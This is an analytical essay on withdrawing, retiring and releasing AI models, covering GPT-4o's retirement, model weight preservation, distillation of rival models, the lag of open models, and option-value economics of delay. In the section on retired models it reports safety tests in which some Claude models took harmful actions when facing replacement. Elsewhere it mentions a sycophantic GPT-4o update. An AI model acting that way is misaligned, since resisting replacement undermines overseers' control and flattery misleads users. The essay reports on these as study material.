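On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons: newer models offered more of the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Of the 500 million weekly users in April 2025, 0.1% would be half a million people. The figure also probably understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, since OpenAI had brought it back for paying users.

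OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else. Outside developers could still use the model through the API, although OpenAI removed one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from the API on 17 February.

This time OpenAI did not back down. Most users had moved to newer models in the six months since the first attempt, and the rest had been told when GPT-4o would be retired, so OpenAI could retire it in February despite the kind of objections it had yielded to in August. In May 2026 the campaigners were still asking for the model's return, or for a paid tier that would include it. #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026) cites 645 survey respondents and more than 1,300 testimonies in support, all from the campaign's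 side.

### How users come to depend on a model

Emotional attachment is a form of dependence that a company can create without intending to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. This can happen even if the model has no wish to survive. If training rewards answers that people like, some users will like the model enough to defend it, even when the developer has good reasons to withdraw it. OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

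Some users, though, had built creative projects around GPT-4o and told OpenAI that they needed time to move them. Others had found it helpful when they were ill or lonely. These users lost something they valued, so not every objection should be treated as a symptom.

Businesses build their workflows around particular models. A company writes its instructions to suit one model, checks the results and connects the model to other software. A newer model may be better on average and still format an invoice differently or fail to follow an instruction that the old one followed. If a company runs 50 automated tasks on one model and an engineer needs two days to adapt and retest each, a forced move takes 100 days of engineering work, even if the new model is cheaper to run. For this reason, OpenAI offers organisations temporary access to some older models, as described in *Legacy Model Access for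 Enterprise and Edu Users*.

Contracts add to the pressure, because a firm that has sold a service built on a hosted model still owes its customers that service when the model becomes unavailable. One Fable 5 customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the US government to overturn the June directive. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, so the company is unlikely to have rebuilt its whole business around it, but access to the newest model may matter to a firm as soon as its competitors have it.

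Switching costs (the money, time and effort needed to change suppliers) fall on customers, but they also make the host more reluctant to withdraw a model. Longer notice and access to older versions reduce the damage from a planned retirement but help much less in an emergency, when the host has to act before anyone has prepared. Having something to fall back on then matters more to customers. Anthropic's other models kept running in June, which must have spared many of its customers a complete stoppage.

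Governments and large companies can also prepare by relying less on the host. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the shutdown was a signal to foreigners not to build their future on American AI. A trade expert quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) said that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers, and the article said Chinese models might benefit. Some of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and if customers respond to a shutdown by downloading one, the next shutdown will have less effect.

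### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they know too little about its harms to say what to change. Once the harms are clear, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

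A company can keep a flawed model running through decisions that each look sensible at the time, as an example with invented figures shows. Soon after launching a model, the company sees weak signs of a flaw that would cause $40 million of harm if real. It puts the chance of that at 2%, so the expected harm is $0.8 million. Withdrawing the model would cost $1 million, so the company leaves it running. Two years later the flaw is certain and will cause another $20 million of harm, but so many customers now rely on the model that withdrawing it would cost $30 million. The company leaves it running again, although withdrawing it at the start for $1 million would have prevented all of the harm.

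GPT-4o's history fits this pattern fairly well. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of when it launched the model a year earlier. By the time the company understood how attached some users were, removing the model hurt them. The dilemma did not arise with the sycophantic update because the flaw was obvious within days, before anyone depended on the update.

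With Fable 5, the government acted when the model was three days old and relatively few people had built anything on it. It also acted on evidence that outsiders could not check and that Anthropic disputed. Early control requires a decision before the facts are established, so whoever decides will sometimes withdraw a model that was no more dangerous than its competitors.

Collingridge argued that people who must decide in ignorance should prefer choices whose errors they can discover and correct easily. For a hosted model, this means looking hard for harm in the first weeks, keeping the previous version ready and helping customers to maintain alternatives. The February retirement of GPT-4o suggests that dependence on a particular model can fade if the host offers a good substitute, but most of those users moved to another OpenAI model and so still depended on the host.

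### Retired models in storage

Withdrawing a model ends public access to it, but the host normally keeps the weights. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, that retiring a model has downsides even when its successor is better. Some users value a particular model, and researchers lose the chance to study it. Anthropic also cited safety tests in which some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and it raised the possibility that retirement affects the models' welfare.

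Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. It will also write a report on each model it retires and interview the model about its development and use. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

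Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights makes retirement reversible, but it does not oblige the company to put an old model back into service. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, quotes the company's reason for retiring models, which is that the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number. A user who misses Opus 3 gains little from stored weights, though researchers could gain more if Anthropic let them run old models. But a stored model could also be stolen, so a company that withdrew a model because it was dangerous would have to guard the weights for as long as it kept them.

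### What a shutdown leaves in place

After a host switches off a model, the essays, images and medical advice it produced remain in people's files and memories. The exploit code that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers also remains, and would work just as well after 12 June as before. A host can delete conversations from its own servers, but not the copies users have made.

When a developer withdraws a hosted model, programs that send requests to it stop working or have to use another model, but programs it helped to write keep running, along with any mistakes in them. If the developer later learns that the model often made a certain error in the code it wrote, the shutdown prevents new cases, but programmers still have to find and repair the old ones.

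AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, can leave more serious damage behind. The security executive Danny Jenkins told Herrera and Nolan that in a demonstration he had used a Claude model less powerful than Fable 5 to take over a machine completely with ransomware, which locks up files until the owner pays. Switching off the model would not unlock those files, reverse a payment that an agent had sent or restore a database that it had deleted. The owner needs a backup, a cooperative bank or a court, and the host can help mainly by supplying its records of what the agent did.

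Some of the effects that remain after a developer withdraws access are useful. Companies that used Mythos to find weaknesses in their software could keep repairing them afterwards, and the repairs will last.

Competitors also keep what they have learned, including any outputs they saved for distillation. If a Chinese group had access to Mythos, as the White House suspected, the June shutdown stopped it from collecting more outputs, but it kept those it already had.

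## How one release helps others reach the same capability

A competitor can distill a model, read its developer's papers, hire people who built it, or start from a similar model that someone else has given away. Only some of these methods depend on a company having released something.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examines how far such routes can take developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

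### Proof that it can be done

A laboratory that tries an untested idea risks wasting researchers' time and computing power. Once a competitor has shown that the idea works, the risk is much smaller, and managers who had refused to fund it may change their minds. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes after the first person did.

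A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. They did this with limited public information. Several companies also released reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, within months of the first one, OpenAI's o1. Some did so with several times less computing power.

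Some advances take longer to spread than others. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a set of machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 required a very large training run, whereas developers could add reasoning to models they already had. Epoch AI estimates that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

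### Published methods and people who change jobs

Competitors learn from technical papers which method worked and sometimes how to repeat it. However, the leading developers read them too. DeepSeek developed GRPO, a way of running reinforcement learning that needs less computing power, and a company with ten times as many chips can use it just as well. Smaller developers that copy methods also still have to do their own research. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could just copy published methods.

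Researchers who change employers can bring knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which promising ideas failed. Epoch AI notes that people often move from leading laboratories to smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, but that others move the other way. The leading laboratories pay more, with a junior research scientist earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much these moves speed up anyone's work, and it doubts that smaller companies gain much more from them than the leaders do.

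Researchers can take their knowledge to a new employer whether or not the old one ever released the model they worked on.

### How distillation works

To distil a stronger hosted model, called the teacher, a developer writes many prompts that cover the skills it wants and sends them to the teacher. It saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and discards the bad ones. For programming tasks, it can find the bad answers automatically by running the code. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the saved answers to the same prompts. The developer can also use the teacher to generate practice tasks or to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

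AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission.

The student usually ends up weaker than the teacher, especially if it is much smaller. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models were the students. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

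Distillation can still save a lot of computing power, though nobody knows exactly how much. In the Qwen experiment, it cut the computing power needed severalfold on a science test and by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold but doesn't remove it. A student model that has only copied answers probably needs large-scale practice of its own before it can reason well across many kinds of task.

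### Anthropic's allegations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of secretly distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

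Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers instead. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. The requests focused on programming, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek's accounts also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would make good training material.

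Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. Some of the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

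A similar complaint concerns Google's Gemini, which one actor allegedly prompted more than 100,000 times, according to Fast Company Middle East.

Anthropic's announcement contains no response from the three companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories reject the wider belief that distillation explains their progress, but that general denial doesn't establish who controlled the accounts. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) described a years-long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

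Outsiders cannot check the attribution, because Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records. It also published no measurement of how much the outputs improved any of the companies' models. Yet it claims that their progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and it uses this to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported such limits, so its claim about their progress needs more evidence than the simpler claim that the accounts existed.

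The volume of exchanges suggests that distillation mattered more for some of the accused companies than for others. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were equally long, they contained only about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with the roughly 4 billion that Epoch AI estimates are needed to distil DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax's alleged total was therefore large enough to make a real difference to a model's later training. DeepSeek's looks too small for wholesale copying, though it could have helped with particular skills or with grading.

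### Open models as a starting point

A published model spares other developers the costly first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. They can go straight to post-training, which turns this general knowledge into useful skills.

Z.ai showed how much post-training can add. It released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that both models use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.2's weights were public, so another company could have started from nearly the same point, though without Z.ai's training data or its experience with the model.

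Developers can also use an open-weight model as the teacher in distillation. They can run it on their own servers, where no outside provider can count their requests or cut off their access.

### How far behind are the followers?

The lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it appears in a rival or open-weight one. Organisations measure it in different ways.

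Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. For each day in the period, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averages the gaps between the two dates.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks that a model must attack in a long series of steps. AISI then looks for earlier closed models with similar results.

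CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θ_i and each task *j* a difficulty δ_j, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j))).

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit the results in five subject areas, then compares each Chinese model with older American models of similar ability. It applied the method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and to a later model in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

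Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, instead estimated a trend from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware reports the result in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 on a separate Epoch AI index of hacking skills.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
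|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking skills, open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | About 8 months |
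| CAISI | GLM-5.2 overall | About 6 months, from release dates |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking skills | About 4 months, from release dates |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's estimate | Length of tasks, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of how far V4 Pro trails the leading American models depend heavily on the tests used. DeepSeek's own results put the gap at about two months, while CAISI's put it at eight. CAISI found that V4 Pro nearly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, scoring 90% to Opus's 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% to Opus's 60%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, intentionally or not. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so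 its estimate probably better reflects how the model would do on unfamiliar work.

The estimated lag also depends on how catching up is defined. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. If the open model's best estimate must be strictly higher, the lag for 2026 grows from four months to six. Epoch AI also warns that its figures may be too low because companies withhold some of their best models, which are therefore missing from the comparison.

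Researchers have also estimated the lag between countries. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. This lag may differ from the one between open and closed models, because American companies have also published strong open models.

These differences make it hard to tell whether followers are catching up. AISI saw the lag in hacking skills shrink between 2025 and July 2026, but Barry's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range. The leaders may have pulled away again, or the difference may come from the indices themselves. AISI cautioned that its result didn't show whether open models would match the jump in hacking skills that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

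A lag measured in months can also hide a difference that matters to an attacker. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included 41 tasks built on known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The strongest models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

A model that trails the leaders may still be good enough to do damage. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. AISI therefore treats this lag behind the leaders as time for defenders to prepare, and in this case they would need to use it to get updates out faster.

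In Mozilla's data, according to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. People with ordinary equipment are therefore further behind than the headline lag suggests, though Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models from a year or less earlier.

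### What falling costs do on their own

Training a model with the same capability gets cheaper as developers find better methods and data. If a model costs $100 million to train today and efficiency improves threefold each year, an equally capable model would cost $100 million / 3² ≈ $11 million to train in two years. With a sixfold improvement each year, it would cost $100 million / 6² ≈ $3 million.

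A company with $10 million to spend would have to wait about 25 months in the first case and 15 in the second. Both rates are uncertain because measured savings depend heavily on the test and on what the developers count. A forecast for a particular capability could easily be wrong by more than the 10-month difference between these estimates. The example also leaves out the failed experiments that come before a successful training run.

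Some of these improvements come from copying the leaders, but researchers would have found others anyway, so competitors would eventually reach the same capability even if the first developer never released its model.

### Did the release cause it?

It is well established that rivals catch up within months of a release. It is much harder to show that the release caused them to catch up, or even saved them much time, because two companies working on the same idea will often finish a few months apart without any contact.

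Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computing power for DeepSeek-R1 as OpenAI had used for o1, although it calls its figure for o1 speculative. At the rates in the example above, general progress over the four months between the two models would have reduced the computing power needed by only 31% to 45%, rather than 90%. If the estimate is right, something else must explain the rest of the reduction. DeepSeek may have learned from o1, but it may also have found more efficient methods itself or avoided OpenAI's mistakes.

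Dated internal records would be good evidence of whether a release influenced a rival's work. If a company began a project before its rival's launch and kept to its original plan, the launch probably had little effect. By contrast, MiniMax's alleged switch to a new Claude model within a day of its launch is fairly strong evidence that the release changed what MiniMax did, but it doesn't show how much worse MiniMax's next model would have been without the release.

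Researchers could measure that more directly by comparing two copies of a model, one trained with the teacher's answers and one without. They could also check whether the lag grows when distillation becomes harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models could now fall as much as nine months behind. But the US government tightened the rules on renting advanced chips in Asia at about the same time, and Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. If the lag grows, the defences, the chip shortage or both could be responsible.

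The best way to tell how much a release helps others would be to compare similar capabilities that companies released, announced but withheld, or kept secret. Few cases are similar enough, and outsiders don't know about the secret ones. Withholding a model does at least prevent competitors from training their own models on its answers. Epoch AI expects that leading companies could make this practice, called distillation, much harder by limiting their best models to selected customers.

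When a company announces a model but withholds it, competitors still learn that it works. If the company also publishes test results, they learn which tasks the model can do and what performance they need to match. That may be enough to justify a large investment. Outsiders similarly set out to replicate GPT-2 before OpenAI had released the full version. A company could avoid informing competitors by saying nothing, but then the people who maintain vulnerable software would get no warning.

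## What waiting is worth before an irreversible step

A developer that holds back a finished model for a year gives up whatever good the model would have done in that time, but it can still decide whether to publish once it knows more. Economists worked out how to value that option in the 1970s, while studying whether governments should build on wild land.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests whose value to later generations was unknown. Henry proved that planners who decide by replacing the unknown value with an average make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. This is called the irreversibility effect. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached the same conclusion about the development of natural areas.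 A planner cannot bring back a felled forest, so only a planner who has waited can act on news about the forest's value.

Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from related ideas. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, it arises when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and delay brings information. Delay has no quasi-option value if it cannot reduce the uncertainty.

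### A release over two periods

Suppose a new model does 10 units of good per period if it is safe and 80 units of harm per period if it is harmful. The chance that it is safe is 0.9. There are two periods, and by the end of the first the developer will know if the model is safe, even without releasing it. The figures are invented, and the units measure the effect on society as a whole.

The ordinary expected value of immediate release is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1 per period, or 2 over both periods. Because this is positive, it supports immediate release. This calculation counts the second period as a repeat of the first and leaves out what the developer will have learned by then.

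| Choice | Total if safe | Total if harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, irreversibly | 20 | −160 | 2 |
| Wait one period, then release only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Release now, withdraw if harmful | 20 | −80 | 10 |

Waiting is worth 9 in both cases. Releasing at once is worth 10 if the developer can withdraw the model and 2 if it cannot, so the developer should release at once in the first case and wait in the second. The model, the odds and the speed of learning are the same in both cases, so irreversibility alone changes the choice.

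By waiting, society gives up an expected gain of 1 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 8 in the second (a 0.1 chance of losing 80). Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the equivalent rule for businesses, which should commit to an investment they cannot undo only when deferring it costs more than the information from waiting is worth.

A developer that waited and learned nothing would still release the model in the second period, for an expected payoff of 1, while one that learned the truth would expect 9. The difference of 8 is the option value, which *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines as the gain from new information for someone who has waited.

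Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility counts against a step, not that irreversible steps are always wrong. In the example, immediate irreversible release is better than waiting if the chance of harm is below 1 in 17, or about 5.9%. The ordinary sum favors release at any chance below 1 in 9, or about 11.1%. Between those two figures, it favors release even though the developer should wait.

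In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) calculated the value of keeping the option to preserve a mountainous tract in Mexico, home to a perennial wild relative of corn. On their partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefits were about $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.8 billion from preserving it, yet the option value was still $328 million. Development should therefore go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

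Their proof covers all-or-nothing choices, and publishing weights is more or less that kind of choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail for people who strongly prefer their benefits spread evenly over time.

### A rival with the same model

Caution looks pointless if somebody else is about to publish the same thing. Suppose that a rival releases the same model irrevocably at the end of the wait with probability *q*, whatever the wait has revealed. Society then gets an average of 1 in the second period instead of 9, so waiting is worth

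(1 − *q*) × 9 + *q* × 1 = 9 − 8*q*.

The value of waiting stays above 2, the value of releasing now, until *q*, the probability that the rival releases, reaches 0.875. Releasing now is therefore the better choice only if the developer is very confident that its rival will release. Even if the rival were certain to release, waiting would deprive society of only the first period's expected value of 1.

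The formula also assumes that nobody uses the extra time to prepare. If repairing vulnerable software during the wait halved the harm from a dangerous model, from 80 to 40, a rival's release would leave an average of 5 instead of 1. Waiting would then be better than immediate release for every value of *q*. Clear evidence of danger might also lower *q* by giving the rival or its government a reason to stop.

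### A wait that teaches nothing

The example assumes that a developer can find out whether a model is harmful without releasing it, but some harms may appear only in use. Let *r* be the probability that the developer learns nothing by waiting. If it learns nothing, the expected value of releasing the model in the second period is 1. Waiting is therefore worth 9 − 8*r*, the same formula with *r* in place of *q*, and is again the better choice as long as *r* is below 0.875.

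The two objections are stronger together. If *q* and *r* are independent, waiting has its full value only when the rival holds back and the wait is informative, so it is worth 1 + 8(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). If *q* is 0.7 and the wait is certain to be informative, waiting is worth 3.4. If *q* and *r* are both 0.7, waiting is worth about 1.7, and the developer should release the model now.

But the need to learn from use is a poor argument for an irreversible release, because the developer could not stop the harm after discovering it. It is a much better argument for a hosted release, which the developer can withdraw. As long as use reveals the harm within the first period, a hosted release is worth 10 however high *r* is.

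These are all payoffs to society. A developer collects revenue from a model, while other people may bear most of the harm. A developer that kept the full 10 and bore only a tenth of the 80 would expect 16.4 from immediate irreversible release and 9 from waiting, so it would release the model immediately even if it had judged the risk correctly.

### Economic models of adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their mathematical model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which would do more damage the more capable the technology had become. Some sectors that had adopted it would then be unable to switch back.

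While no disaster happens, people become more confident that none will. If *μ* is the probability they give to a disaster and *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, *μ* changes at the rate

−*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, taking into account the chance that adoption can't be reversed. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore adopt first. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

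Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial 20% chance of disaster. If there is a disaster, it arrives after 20 years on average, leaves half the adopting sectors stuck and does damage of one to five times their output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one has fallen only to about 8%.

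If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth can justify slower adoption because it makes a disaster more damaging. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. If the potential damage is small compared with output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they count only the damage that falls on them. The government can correct this with a separate tax for each sector, if it knows enough to set them. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which less dangerous sectors adopt freely and the most dangerous ones have to wait until the technology looks safe.

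The 40-year figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true values of these parameters. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume, for simplicity, that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone adopts the technology, and their conclusion depends on that assumption.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his two-period model, people learn about harms from adoption itself. If AI is harmful and adoption reaches 30%, there is a 30% chance that people discover the harm before the second period.

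When society can reverse adoption, this kind of learning is a reason to adopt faster. It can justify a trial whose expected harm at first exceeds its expected benefit. In the release example, a reversible release has a negative expected value in the first period if the chance of harm is above 11.1%. It is still worthwhile up to 20%, because society continues with the model in the second period only if it has turned out to be safe.

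Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn favors more moderate choices. A planner who would otherwise adopt AI everywhere should hold back a little, and one who would otherwise reject it may do better to try some. At a 10% chance of harm, the best first-period adoption level in the paper's example is about 56%, which is worth 3.5, compared with 2 for full adoption and 1 for none.

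Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Fisher and Hanemann drew a similar distinction in 1985. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study a wild plant without anyone building on its habitat. An AI laboratory can test whether a model writes working attack code, but it is less able to predict how people will change their behaviour. Gans gives the example of education, where generative AI may make assessment harder and discourage students but also offer new ways to learn over the longer term. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without real use.

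Both studies examine how widely people should use AI, and both assume that a planner can set the level of adoption. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no planner can reliably hold adoption at 56%.

### OpenAI's case for gradual deployment

OpenAI calls its version of learning from use "iterative deployment". Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for releasing successively more powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The company expects powerful AI to greatly speed up change in the world, and argues that a gradual transition would give people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass laws.

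OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases its argument on a view of how AI progresses. If progress is continuous, each system is similar enough to the next that developers can learn from its failures. If AGI arrived in one sudden leap, experience with earlier systems would help much less, and extreme caution with them would make more sense. OpenAI now says it initially declined to release GPT-2 in full because it held this second view. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputes that account in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, arguing that GPT-2's staged release was already a form of gradual deployment.

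The flattering update to GPT-4o supports OpenAI's argument, since users noticed within days what formal tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. In this case, though, the company learned from use without releasing the model to the public.

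The argument also depends on whether the developer hosts the model. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI described how it had stopped people who were using its models to help with cyberattacks, and acknowledged that it could not have done so if it had widely released the weights.

Deploying a model to hundreds of millions of people may also create dependence faster than it produces knowledge, which is Collingridge's dilemma. A company that earns money from deployment has reasons to favour it that are unrelated to learning.

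### The benefits forgone

In nine cases out of ten, the developer in the example waits and finds that the model was safe. Waiting was still the better decision, but people went without 10 units of good. Some of those losses may be permanent. If the model would have helped doctors diagnose a disease earlier, its later release does nothing for a patient who died during the wait. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy. Governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they also cannot undo the warming that happens while they wait for better science.

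AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that keeping the best models closed would not only delay products but also force users to rent essential technology from a few companies, without being able to inspect or adapt it. Developers had by then shared 140,000 variants of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models, which gives some idea of how much outside experimentation closed models would prevent. The commentary acknowledges that open models may be impossible to withdraw, but supports restricting them only when the evidence meets a minimum level of confidence.

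This conflicts with the irreversibility effect, under which weak evidence is a reason to wait if better evidence is coming. The commentary's argument is stronger against an indefinite delay. If nobody uses the time to test the model, the developer loses more of the model's useful life and learns nothing. Even useful tests can take too long. In the example, a developer that needed both periods to learn whether its model was safe would gain nothing from waiting, because the model's useful life would be over.

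### What staged release can and cannot do

In Business and Finance, Gans warned that a pause would delay the benefits of AI, and favoured small experiments while people can still limit the damage. Staged release follows the same idea, and the example shows when it works.

Hosted release was worth 10 only because withdrawal ended all the harm. Suppose instead that the developer withdraws a harmful model but a share *k* of the harm continues in the second period, perhaps because criminals keep the attack code the model wrote. Hosted release is then worth 10 − 8*k*, and an informative wait is better once *k* exceeds one eighth. If half the harm continues, full hosted release is worth 6.

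Now suppose the developer first gives access to a tenth of its users, and this is enough to show whether the model is harmful. The expected gain in the first period falls to 0.1, and the expected harm that continues falls from 4 to 0.4. The staged release is worth 0.1 + 9 − 0.4 = 8.7. Waiting would be worth 9 if it were sure to be informative, but only 5 if there were an even chance that it taught nothing. If the chance is even, staged release is the best choice, because the developer learns from actual use while exposing few people to the harm.

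A staged release is worth much less if a tenth of the users is too few to reveal harm reliably. Under Gans's assumption, they would expose a harmful model only a tenth of the time, and the value of the staged release would fall from 8.7 to about 1.9. A small trial can easily miss rare harms. If a model seriously injures one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 1% chance of including a single case, while a release to 100 million would injure about 1,000. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on the model, can take longer to appear than a company is willing to run a trial. A trial limited to vetted partners won't show what criminals would do with the model.

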